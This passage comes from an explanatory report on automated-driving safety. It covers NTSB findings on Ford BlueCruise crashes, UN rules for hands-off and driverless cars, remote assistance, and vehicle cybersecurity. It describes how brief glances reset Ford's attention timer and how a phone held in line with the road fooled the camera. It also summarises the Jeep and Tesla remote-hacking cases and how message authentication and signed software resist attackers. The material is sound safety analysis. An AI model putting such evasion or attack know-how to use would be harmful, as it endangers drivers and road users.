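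| Where the driver looked | Duration (s) | Ford's timer afterwards (s) | Euro NCAP total afterwards (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Road | 0.4 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Central screen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Road | 0.2 | 0 | 4.0 |

Ford's timer never passed 1.6 seconds. The monitoring software rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, although he spent 80% of the time looking at the screen. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole journey without receiving an alert, even though he would be looking away 96% of the time.

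If the San Antonio pattern had continued, the Euro NCAP total would have reached 10 seconds after 12.4 seconds. But the rule misses a driver who repeatedly looks away for 2.9 seconds and back for 2. Each look back clears the total, and each look away stays below Euro NCAP's separate 3-second limit for a single long glance. The driver would spend 59% of the time looking elsewhere, which is still far better than 96%, mainly because a two-second look is long enough to notice something.

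The five recorded seconds cannot show whether Euro NCAP's rule would have produced a warning in San Antonio, because they account for only 4 seconds of the driver's time looking away. The rest of that time is inferred from two alerts the car issued, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert followed at least 5 seconds of looking away, and possibly 8; the transmitted data do not show which. The NTSB adds both periods to the final 4 seconds and concludes that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

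That estimate seems too high for the last 30 seconds before impact. The look that triggered the first alert began at least 34 seconds before impact, so only about one second of it falls within that period, which brings the documented total to 10 to 13 seconds. The true figure could still be within the agency's range, because the driver may have looked away at other times. The agency also describes the last five seconds inconsistently. In one passage it gives a total of 0.4 seconds for the glances at the road, and in another it gives the sequence in the table. The sequence is probably right, since it accounts for all five seconds.

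Whether Euro NCAP's total would have reached its limit depends on whether the driver looked at the road between the two long looks away. Those two looks alone added up to at least 10 seconds in the 30 seconds before the second alert. But 13 to 16 seconds passed between the first alert and the start of the second long look, and a two-second look at the road in that time would have reset the total. The driver quite likely did look up, since alerts are meant to prompt that. There is a similar gap of about three seconds between the second alert and the start of the detailed recording.

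Another warning might also not have prevented the crash, because a driver who had already received two alerts might have disregarded a third. When the second alert sounded, the Honda was still about 267 metres away. Braking at 5 metres per second squared would have stopped the Ford in about 112 metres, so the driver had more than four seconds to react. He apparently looked up, since no stronger warning followed, and then went back to the screen. A rule that adds up short glances would have suited this behaviour better than one that starts afresh each time, and NTSB recommended that Ford adopt one.

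### Philadelphia: eyes in the right direction

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota. The Hyundai's driver had stopped to help the Toyota's driver, whose car had broken down, and both men died. The Mach-E was travelling at about 116 km/h through roadworks with a limit of 72 km/h (45 mph), and its 23-year-old driver was impaired by alcohol.

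The driver had received an alert 26 seconds before the crash, but the camera recorded her as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds. A still image taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

In November 2024, investigators seated another person in the same model and asked him to look at a phone held in the same position. The system classified him as looking at the windscreen. The phone was in his line of sight to the road, and the driver-facing camera could not detect it. NTSB concluded that the system would have allowed the Philadelphia driver to use her phone without an alert. The test involved one man, three inches taller than the driver, in a parked car, so it shows that this error can happen but not how often.

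To catch a driver looking at a phone held in line with the road, the system would have to detect the phone itself or find some other sign that the driver was not watching traffic. A more precise estimate of gaze would not be enough, because the driver looks in the same direction either way. Euro NCAP's criteria include detecting a phone held near the upper part of the wheel.

### What Ford left to the driver

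In both crashes, only the driver was likely to respond to the stopped vehicle. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that at long range the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a car, and that braking without cause would affect the traffic behind. Ford also said it would not expect current emergency braking systems, which combine radar and camera data, to reach the detection confidence needed to brake in conditions like these. It described its handling of false detections as consistent with industry practice.

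Ford's explanation is reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for a road sign can also cause a crash. But it also strengthens the case for strict monitoring. If a maker knows that the car will probably not brake for a stationary vehicle at motorway speed, it knows that the driver will have to brake, and a timer that resets after 0.2 seconds does not check whether the driver is able to. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the 65 mph threshold, so even a driver who had read the manual might have expected the car to slow down.

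NTSB also criticised BlueCruise for letting drivers use it with automatic emergency braking switched off. That option played no part in the two crashes, because emergency braking was on in both cars, although it did not activate. Drivers could also use BlueCruise without the function that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, or set that function to as much as 20 mph above the limit.

In the Philadelphia crash, speeding left the driver about 5 seconds in which the Hyundai was in view, compared with 7.9 seconds at the posted limit. The speed function would have helped only somewhat, because its most permissive setting would still have allowed 65 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB recommended that Ford set a more appropriate speed tolerance and require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use.

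UNECE Regulation 171 is stricter on both points. It prohibits a setting that keeps the car above the detected speed limit by default. It also requires the car to have emergency braking, and allows the autopilot to start only if the other safety systems are "functional". It is not entirely clear whether a working emergency braking system counts as functional when the driver has switched it off.

### Ratings, and whether Ford put a safeguard off

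The version of Euro NCAP that NTSB cites, which makes Ford's design look lax, dates from October 2025. The crashed cars were 2022 models running their original software, the latest available when they crashed. The comparison therefore does not prove that Ford left out a safeguard that was ready in 2022.

Ford's camera already produced the gaze data needed to add up short glances, so the missing part was probably software. To prove that Ford put this off, we would still need dated evidence that a workable version existed before the car went on sale. The agency considers Ford's use of a camera an improvement on systems that rely on torque alone.

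Thresholds still vary between makers. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (July 2026) lets each maker declare its own limits for a single long glance, between 3 and 4 seconds, and for accumulated short glances.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its first ratings of partial automation in March 2024, shortly after the two crashes. Its tests included how accurately systems tracked the driver's eyes and head, whether they detected a driver holding an object, and how well they resisted attempts to fool the hands-on check. Of 14 systems, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor, including BlueCruise. NTSB says the institute and Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems. Both can be true, because a system could do better than many of its rivals and still be poor. These ratings apply to the cars and software of that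 time and are not a guide to what is on sale in late 2026.

### Hands off the wheel under the UN rules

The original text of Regulation 171 required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and left blank the paragraphs meant for hands-off driving. A UN committee adopted the latest amendments, the 02 series, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The amendments cover manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, including away from motorways and when it does not ask for hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). They also strengthen driver monitoring.

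A car may start to overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it on other roads, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). ETSC, which campaigns for safer roads, opposes the change because drivers pay less attention as systems improve and a camera cannot detect when a driver's mind wanders. UNECE accepts both points. ETSC's automation specialist, Frank Mütze, calls it "a recipe for disaster" to ask somebody to monitor a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second.

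When the UN's working party on automated vehicles discussed the draft in January 2026, Norway welcomed the improved monitoring but warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring these systems too close to the automated driving of Level 3 and above. China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough and whether anybody had evaluated them before extending the rules, and Norway asked a similar question.

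According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the task force that wrote the draft replied that each set of amendments adds new uses and is not meant to correct safety deficiencies in earlier ones. The working party's chair added that any regulation should improve safety, and invited delegations to provide data. The first reply explains why the amendments are so frequent but does not answer China's question. The session report mentions no evaluation of the earlier versions, although this would have been the time for delegations to cite one if they had one.

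ETSC's point about attention is well supported, but it also applies to hands-on driving. The drivers in Victor's experiment who hit an obstacle they were looking at had received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Requiring hands on the wheel would therefore not remove the problem, but it does save the time a driver needs to reach for the wheel. Crash data is needed to tell whether stronger eye tracking makes up for that lost time, and it would have been sensible to collect more of it before allowing more hands-off driving.

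GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a further change that would also let cars withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. France's expert said the concept was meant only for the 02 series, and China's expert called it incompatible with Chinese road classification. In May 2026 the working party adopted an amended version, which is due for a vote in November. According to GlobalAutoRegs, other proposed wording would count a look at the dashboard as attention for at most 3 seconds and keep the minimum look at the road at 0.2 seconds.

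### Would stricter warnings backfire?

Stricter monitoring means more warnings, which may annoy drivers into switching the system off. Warnings are already frequent in some cars. In a study by Mueller and colleagues (2025), which NTSB cites, drivers using a hands-on system received a first warning about their hands every 3.2 miles on average, or less than every three minutes at 70 mph.

A driver who turns off the autopilot has to watch the road to stay in the lane, so this may not reduce safety. Turning off emergency braking is worse because it removes protection without replacing it. Drivers should not be able to turn off the monitoring alone and keep the autopilot, and UNECE's rules allow the autopilot to become active only if it can monitor the driver. Some drivers use defeat devices to get around such checks. The same rules require makers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse.

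Drivers also find a warning more annoying when they were paying attention. A camera can spare attentive drivers the false warnings that a torque sensor gives, which is why Regulation 171 allows an extra 5 seconds before a hands-on request. Better measurement can therefore let makers be stricter with distracted drivers and more lenient with attentive ones.

Shared steering may also reduce the need for warnings by keeping drivers involved. The NTSB cites research on systems that yield to a lighter push on the wheel. These systems hold the centre of the lane less precisely, and drivers can feel this, so they are less inclined to leave everything to the car. This only works in systems that require hands on the wheel, so it can't help with the hands-off driving that the UN now permits.

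## What replaces the driver's override when nobody is driving?

A driverless system (Level 4) has no driver whose attention can lapse, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, exempts them from driver monitoring. There is also no driver to correct the software. Replacing the override takes more than one safeguard, because drivers do several jobs in an emergency. They press the pedal harder when the brakes weaken, pick a place to stop, obey a police officer's hand signals and work out what to do when the road is blocked.

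### Brakes and steering that survive a fault

In most cars the driver is the backup. If the power steering motor fails, the driver can still turn the wheels through the steel shaft, and if the brake booster fails, a hard push on the pedal still slows the car. Engineers can therefore let many driver-assistance parts switch themselves off when there is a fault. A driverless car can't switch off its steering at 80 km/h, so a second steering path has to take over if the first fails. Engineers usually fit two brake units that can each stop the car and two sets of windings in the steering motor, with a separate controller and power supply for each.

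Duplicate parts help only if they fail separately. Suppose each of two steering controllers fails once in a million hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in a trillion. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, such as water in a shared connector, the chance is about one in a hundred million, ten thousand times higher. Running the cables along separate routes can therefore reduce the risk more than adding a third controller.

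The car must also detect the failure. Controllers exchange short messages at fixed intervals, and when several in a row go missing, the backup takes over. A controller that keeps sending wrong values is harder to detect. Comparing two controllers can show that one is faulty but not which one, so the car needs a third source of information, such as its measured motion. That measurement can also mislead, because a car that slows less than commanded may have a weak brake or may be on ice.

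None of these checks detects a perception error that occurs while every component is working. If two computers run the same neural network on the same images and one misses an overturned lorry, the other will miss it too. A different kind of sensor, such as lidar beside a camera, may reveal the mistake, but the software must then choose which sensor's data to use.

### Choosing where to stop

When a driverless car cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. It checks which sensors, brakes and steering it can still rely on, chooses a stopping place within reach, warns other traffic, stops and alerts its operator. The European Commission calls the result a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The United Nations rules of 2026 call it a "mitigated risk condition", a more modest term that seems apt, since the San Antonio and Philadelphia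 crashes both began with a car standing in a motorway lane.

Choosing where to stop is a trade-off. A car at 80 km/h that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared stops in its lane after 99 metres, or about nine seconds. Reaching an exit 600 metres ahead at 50 km/h means driving on damaged equipment for 43 seconds. Stopping in the lane is better if the car can no longer detect its surroundings, and the exit is probably better if it has lost only one of its two brake units.

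The UN rules are still vague about where the car should stop. A car that stops just beyond a blind bend has formally reached its mitigated risk condition. SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that makers need not report a completed stop as a failure, even if the place is unsafe or the car nearly hit somebody on the way. In September 2026 Canada proposed naming the lane, the shoulder and a parking space as possible resting positions and requiring the system to select one, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In July the drafters removed wording about the stopping place from their guidance and postponed the case in which a badly chosen place contributes to a collision.

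Sometimes the car should not move at all. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped beneath it. The draft UN rules require a car to stay where it is after a collision unless a road-safety agent, such as a police officer, directs otherwise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objects that help may take a long time to arrive in some places. The objection is fair for a lightly damaged car in a lane with moving traffic, but the car would first have to confirm that nobody is underneath it.

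### What passengers, police and fire crews can do

A robotaxi passenger can usually press a button to ask the car to pull over. This is much weaker than an override, because the software still decides when and where to stop. If the car is doing 50 km/h and has failed to detect a cyclist standing 25 metres ahead, it will reach them in 1.8 seconds, and a request to find a safe stopping place will not help. A button that applied the brakes directly might help, but it would also let a child or a drunk passenger stop the car on a motorway.

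European law gives somewhat more power to an on-board operator, whom the maker may include in its safety concept. The operator can request a minimal risk manoeuvre and, once the car has stopped, ask it to move to a better position at no more than 6 km/h, but may not drive. Some driverless vehicles also have a manual mode and a driver's seat, but under the 2022 text they may switch between modes only when stationary. Nobody can therefore use the steering wheel to override the software while it is driving.

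Police and fire crews need the car to follow their instructions, or they need another way to move it. Draft UN guidance lists instructions that a car may have to follow, such as pulling over, giving way or avoiding a road, and the forms they may take, including sirens, spoken messages and written signs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer may meet this requirement without the driving software, by using remote staff or letting the officer drive. An officer can drive the car only if it has controls.

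### Advice from a distance, and driving from a distance

Remote staff are the nearest substitute for human judgement. The United Kingdom distinguishes four kinds of remote support in an October 2026 paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Remote termination disables the driving feature until someone re-enables it. In remote fleet management, staff only observe. In remote assistance, they supply information while the car continues to drive itself. In remote driving, they steer and brake. European law lets a remote intervention operator do the on-board operator's tasks, but not drive.

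Delay is much more dangerous in remote driving. Suppose a remote driver controls a car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead. The video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the screen and the braking command takes 0.1 seconds to return, so the car travels 4.2 metres during this delay. It covers another 13.9 metres if the driver needs a second to react, and would need 19.3 metres to stop when braking at 5 metres per second squared. The total is 37.4 metres, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h. A driver in the car with the same reactions would have stopped after 33.2 metres, just short of the pedestrian.

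If the connection fails, a remotely driven car has no driver, so it has to detect the failure and stop by itself. At about 50 km/h, it travels another 7 metres if it waits half a second to confirm that the link is down. Remote driving is therefore easier to justify at walking pace, where the car moves less than half a metre during the 0.3-second delay.

With remote assistance, a car that has stopped behind a parked van can wait ten seconds for an answer without moving. If the link fails, the car stays where it is. Either way, it holds up the traffic behind, which may include an ambulance. A cyclist may have pulled alongside since the assistant looked at the picture, so the car must check any suggested path with its own sensors. It cannot check the answer to a question that it could not resolve itself, such as whether a road is closed. Both kinds of link also need protection against impostors.

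Waymo, which operates the largest robotaxi service in the United States, says its remote staff assist the cars but do not drive them. In a 2024 post, the company compared the arrangement to phoning a friend. By its account, the car sends a question with live images, a worker answers or proposes a path, and the driving software decides whether to use the answer. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants, some of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

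One assistant for every 43 cars is enough only if the cars rarely need help at the same moment. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute. When each of the 3,000 cars requests help once an hour, the assistants receive 50 requests a minute. But if a third of the cars request help once every five minutes, the assistants receive 200 requests a minute, and the queue grows by 60 a minute.

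Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some of them asked a remote worker to confirm. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog. Cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service. This could happen without any car breaking down because the cars shared one cautious rule and one pool of helpers, and the power cut triggered the rule in many places at once. Human drivers would have handled the dark signals unevenly, but they would not all have depended on the same remote workers.

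### UN Regulation 185 and its companion

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two matching texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle type before sale. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as covering cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries, including the United States and China, that write international texts into their own rules. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each of these countries is expected to begin that process but may notify the UN that it cannot adopt the text.

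Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that it would take effect in about a month. The text is still a draft in the formal notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the parties have six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The central requirement is that the system drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average crash rate, which includes crashes by drunk drivers and people reading their phones. It is also hard to measure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the benchmark lacks objective criteria, and Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that usually wants tougher rules than carmakers do, largely agrees. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation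 document*, the draft guidance has each maker explain how it applies the benchmark and presumes no single approach is better, so two makers could pass by quite different tests.

The rules also cover handing control to a person, where the vehicle allows it. Some systems rely on a fallback user, who must be awake and correctly seated. If there is no time for a safe handover, the car is meant to enter a mitigated risk condition. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC want the text to say this more clearly. They also worry that readers could take the present wording to mean that the system must start switching off whenever a user asks. Under their proposals, the system would hand over gradually, keep the car under control throughout, and cancel the handover if the user was not ready, whereas a Level 2 driver's override does not depend on readiness.

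Most of the remaining requirements concern the maker. It must run a safety management system, which auditors inspect and which sets out written responsibilities and procedures for the vehicle from design to retirement. It must also submit a safety case backed by simulation, track tests and road tests, and the authority may run its own tests. After release, the maker monitors its cars, promptly notifies authorities of critical events and periodically reports wider trends. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring after release than on pass-or-fail tests.

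This approach is reasonable for software that must handle an endless variety of situations, since a maker could tune a car to pass any fixed test. It also depends heavily on the quality of the review. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance wants makers to be able to use their own staff as reviewers, and argues that no government has the technical capacity to assess a safety case in the depth set out in the rules. If governments do lack that capacity, they have reason to build it, and until they do, an approval may be weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

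The working group listed remote assistance and connectivity among the matters the first version does not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This is a serious gap for a service that depends on both. The United Kingdom has suggested agreeing on definitions first and possibly adding requirements later for how a car must behave when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened in San Francisco. A successor group has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on remote assistance and emergency crews.

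### The Cybercab

Tesla put a small number of its Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the car lacks the usual permanently attached steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. This does not rule out controls that staff could plug in to move a stranded car, though NHTSA does not describe any.

American makers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab meets all applicable federal safety standards. That claim depends heavily on which standards count as applicable. A standard for brake pedals could be read as requiring a pedal, or as irrelevant to a car that has none. NHTSA had already studied how 81 federal standards apply to unusual designs, including automated ones, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*. On the day the service began, NHTSA opened audit query AQ26002, which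 covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency will examine the data behind Tesla's certification, including how much Tesla relied on treating certain standards as inapplicable.

An audit query is a request for evidence and does not imply a violation. On 9 October NHTSA also opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as the petitioner's evidence and reports no crashes or injuries. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, it illustrates the concern about cars without controls, because a passenger who saw the school sign could not have slowed the car.

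### Is an empty driver's seat safer?

The case for removing the driver starts with the evidence on attention. A supervisor who stares at a screen, as in San Antonio, provides little protection, and a maker can use the promise of supervision to excuse a system that isn't good enough to drive alone. With no driver to blame for inattention, the maker has to make the software and its backups work.

Waymo's crash record supports this argument up to a point. In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury than human drivers in the same cities, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. The first figure is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%, because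 such crashes are rare. The distance is also too short to compare death rates reliably, since at the American average of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death over that distance.

The researchers worked for Waymo, but the company must report its crashes to NHTSA, which makes it harder to leave any out. The human benchmark is less certain because drivers do not report every minor crash, and the researchers had to correct for this. The study compares Waymo's whole operation, including remote staff, with people driving ordinary cars, not with people supervising a Level 2 system. It therefore shows that Waymo crashes less than human drivers do, but not how much of the benefit comes from removing an inattentive supervisor. Crash counts also leave out the harm done when a stopped car delays a fire engine. Consumer Reports wants makers'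 reports to NHTSA to state whether remote staff were involved and to include the miles driven with the system engaged, which would make later comparisons more informative.

The argument for keeping a human in the driver's seat is that a person fails for different reasons than the software does. Backup computers often share the software's code, and remote assistants see the road through the car's own cameras. Even poor supervisors catch some errors, and most of the drivers in Victor's test-track experiment avoided the obstacle. Removing the supervisor would be reckless if the system often makes mistakes, but when mistakes are very rare, a supervisor may add little and may also take over wrongly.

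Both arguments apply to any car with an empty driver's seat, whether or not it has a steering wheel. Waymo's cars still have wheels and pedals, but nobody is there to use them, so they lost this check too. Removing the controls matters mainly after the car has stopped. A police officer or a Waymo employee can get into a Waymo car that is blocking a junction and drive it away. A stranded Cybercab can be moved only if its software recovers, a remote worker gets it moving, someone plugs in a set of controls, or a truck tows it.

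## What protects an autopilot from outside tampering?

The safeguards described so far depend on commands inside the car coming from the right source. The brake controller normally cannot distinguish a genuine request to slow down from a good imitation, so an intruder who can send such requests may be able to override the driver.

A driver can add to the computer's braking by pressing the brake pedal, but no pedal directly releases brakes that the computer has applied. Pressing the accelerator often cancels an autopilot's braking, but only because software treats it as an override. Steering is safer only in a car with a steel shaft connecting the steering wheel to the front wheels, and only while software limits the steering motor's torque. A separate controller that caps the autopilot's commands, like the one in openpilot, helps only while nobody has replaced the controller's own software.

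In a 2017 talk, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also called a "fleet-wide hack" one of the biggest concerns for autonomous vehicles and spoke of giving people in the car override authority whatever the car is doing, according to Security Today's *Preventing a “Fleet-wide” Hack is Tesla’s Top Security Priority* (2017). Such an override has to work without any software the intruder may control. A switch that cuts power to the drive motors would meet this requirement, but it would not release the brakes or keep the car in its lane.

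### The layers between a stranger and the brakes

The carmaker's own servers need the strictest protection, because they can send software to every connected car the company has sold. Access control limits what each employee's account can do, requires more than a password to log in, and can require two people to approve a release. This prevents an attacker from using one stolen password to reach a whole fleet, but it doesn't protect against someone who attacks a car directly.

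Inside the car, a small computer called a gateway separates the network for the modem and entertainment system from the one for the brakes and steering, and forwards only approved types of message. For example, it may pass the car's speed to the radio so that the radio can adjust its volume, but it blocks braking requests from the radio. An autopilot makes this separation harder because its computer may take in maps and traffic data from outside and must also command the brakes.

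Authenticated messages protect the driving network itself. On CAN, the most common type of network in cars, a message carries a label for its content but no proof of who sent it. Authentication adds a code that only a holder of a secret key can compute, and a counter that keeps a recorded message from being accepted again later. The code has to be short because a classic CAN message holds only 8 bytes of data. With a 24-bit code, a random guess has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being right. An intruder who sends 100 guesses a second would have a 2% chance of guessing correctly within an hour, and a forged message that was accepted would affect the brakes only until the next genuine one arrived.

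The code does not help if the intruder has taken over the autopilot computer, which holds the key. Secure start-up makes such a takeover harder to sustain. A small program fixed permanently in the chip checks the digital signature of the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after. The maker signs the programs with a secret private key, and the car holds a public key that can verify signatures but not forge them. If somebody has altered the stored software, the check fails and the computer does not run it. An intruder can still exploit a mistake in genuine software while it is running, but has to repeat the attack after each restart.

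Updates need the same signature check, plus rollback protection. An old version with a known flaw also carries a genuine signature, so an attacker could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that records the oldest version the car may accept. However, the testing company UL points out that a car must be able to return to its previous state when an update fails. Engineers can meet both needs by raising the counter only after the new version has run properly. A car on version 7 can then return to it if version 8 fails to install, but will refuse version 7 once version 8 works.

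Intrusion detection looks for unusual network traffic, such as a wheel-speed message that should arrive every 10 milliseconds but starts arriving every two. It can warn the maker about an attack that the other layers missed. Reacting inside the car is harder, because shutting down a suspect steering controller at 110 km/h may be as dangerous as leaving it on.

The last layer is a process for finding and fixing flaws. Outside researchers need an address to report to and assurance that the company will not sue them. The company then needs people to assess the report, a way to deliver the fix, and a deadline.

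### Scoring a false braking command

These protections cost money and use computing time, so engineers have to decide which parts of the car need them. Most use ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the standard closely matches the UN's security rules. The engineers identify something worth protecting, describe how an attacker could harm people through it, and rate the harm and the feasibility of the attack. These ratings combine into a risk value from 1 to 5. The engineers then remove the risk, reduce it, share it (with an insurer, for instance) or accept it, and write requirements to match.

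A false command could make a car brake hard on a motorway. If two cars are travelling 30 metres apart at 100 km/h, the front one might brake at 8 metres per second squared, while the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The gap after *t* seconds is then 30 − 4*t*² + 3(*t* − 1.5)² metres, which reaches zero after about 3 seconds, when the rear car is still 54 km/h faster than the front one. People could die, so the impact is "severe", the highest of four grades.

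An annex to the standard includes an example scheme for rating the feasibility of an attack, in which harder attacks get more points. The table applies this scheme to an imaginary design before and after engineers improve it.

| What the attacker needs | First design | Points | Improved design | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month | 4 | More than six months | 19 |
| Skill | One expert | 6 | Several experts | 8 |
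| Knowledge of the design | Restricted | 3 | Confidential | 7 |
| Access to the car | Easy | 1 | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 18 | | 42 |

A total of 14 to 19 points makes the attack's feasibility "medium". With a severe impact, the risk value in the annex's example matrix is 4, which is too high to accept, so the engineers write three requirements to reduce it. The brake controller must reject any request without a valid code, the gateway must block braking requests from the modem's side, and both must run only signed software. With these requirements met, the attack scores 42 points. Its feasibility falls to "very low" and the risk value to 2, which the maker might accept while it watches for new attacks.

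The crash would be just as bad as before, so the whole improvement comes from the difficulty of the attack, which can change suddenly. If somebody publishes a working tool, an attacker may need only a day, moderate skill, public information and a laptop. The total then falls to about 4 points and the risk value rises to 5, although nothing in the car has changed. The scheme also doesn't count how many cars one attack can reach, which is a serious omission for vehicles that share software.

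### The Jeep recall

In the best-documented case of missing layers, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee through its radio while a reporter was driving (*Wired*, July 2015). They could affect the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016). Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles with similar radios.

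The company had known of the weakness for 18 months. Its American subsidiary, FCA US (2015), gave the regulator a chronology showing that an outside firm's security test in January 2014 had found a communications port left open by mistake and a firewall that let almost anything through. The radio's supplier started work on corrections at once, and new cars had both from July 2014. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait until July 2015.

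Fiat Chrysler argued that the flaw was not a safety defect, which it would have had to report within five days, and that nobody had known the precise method of attack before that month (Claims Journal, 2015). The argument has some merit, because an open port does not by itself give an attacker access to the brakes. NHTSA reviewed 30 complaints and field reports that mentioned hacking or odd behaviour, 26 of which came after the magazine article, and confirmed hacking in none of them. But the general danger was already public knowledge. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, points to a 2011 paper that described similar attacks on cars.

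Here the company put off a repair rather than a safeguard at launch, and the evidence is unusually good because new cars had the correction for a year while older ones did not. Leaving the port open for a year is hard to justify, even if the early correction was incomplete. The company made further improvements in January and July 2015, and the recall covered even the newest of the affected models, which might justify a shorter wait for one complete update. Once the matter was public, the mobile network closed the port remotely across the country, without any action by owners. This happened on 23 July, eight days after Fiat Chrysler first called NHTSA.

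The software repair itself took much longer to reach everyone. The company had repaired 38% of the recalled vehicles by its first quarterly report, in October 2015, and 80% by July 2016, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016). A year later it had repaired 98.6%, with about 19,000 vehicles remaining, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

### Tesla and signed software

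Tesla, which could send repairs over the air, responded much faster to a similar finding. In September 2016, researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, showed that they could remotely brake a moving Model S. Tesla issued a fix within ten days of the report. It rated the risk to customers as very low because the attack required a driver to use the car's web browser near a malicious wi-fi hotspot, according to Fortune's *Tesla Fixes Security Bugs After Claims of Model S ‘White Hat’ Hack* (2016).

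The Model S already had a gateway between its entertainment and driving networks, but the researchers could defeat it because the car did not verify that the gateway's software came from Tesla. Tesla therefore added code signing along with the repairs, as Help Net Security's *Tesla introduces code signing to harden their cars’ security* explains. JB Straubel, then Tesla's technology chief, called signing "something we've wanted to do for a while". Electrek's *Tesla releases more details on the Chinese hack and the subsequent fix* reports that Tesla had been working on it for months and released it early because of the findings.

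Straubel's remark is good evidence that Tesla knew of the safeguard while it was selling cars without it. It is less certain that the safeguard was available then. Phones and computers had used signed software for years, but a car has many small controllers from different suppliers, and adapting the method to them takes work. Tesla finished that work within ten days of the report, so the safeguard was probably close to ready, and Tesla seems to have put it off for a few months. Other large carmakers were slower still. Help Net Security reports that Josh Corman, a founder of the security group I Am the Cavalry, attributed their resistance partly to weaker control over suppliers, dealers and independent mechanics.

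In 2017 the same researchers found new flaws, got past the signing check and controlled a Model X's brakes. They told Tesla in June, and most active cars had the repair in July, according to Xinhua (2017). Song reports in *Tencent lab publishes findings on Tesla Autopilot flaws* that they later compromised the Autopilot computer in a Model S and steered the car with a wireless gamepad, even when Autopilot was off. Switching Autopilot off would therefore not have stopped such an attack. Tesla replied that two of the three flaws in this later set were not real-world scenarios and that it had patched the third.

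### Servers and road signs

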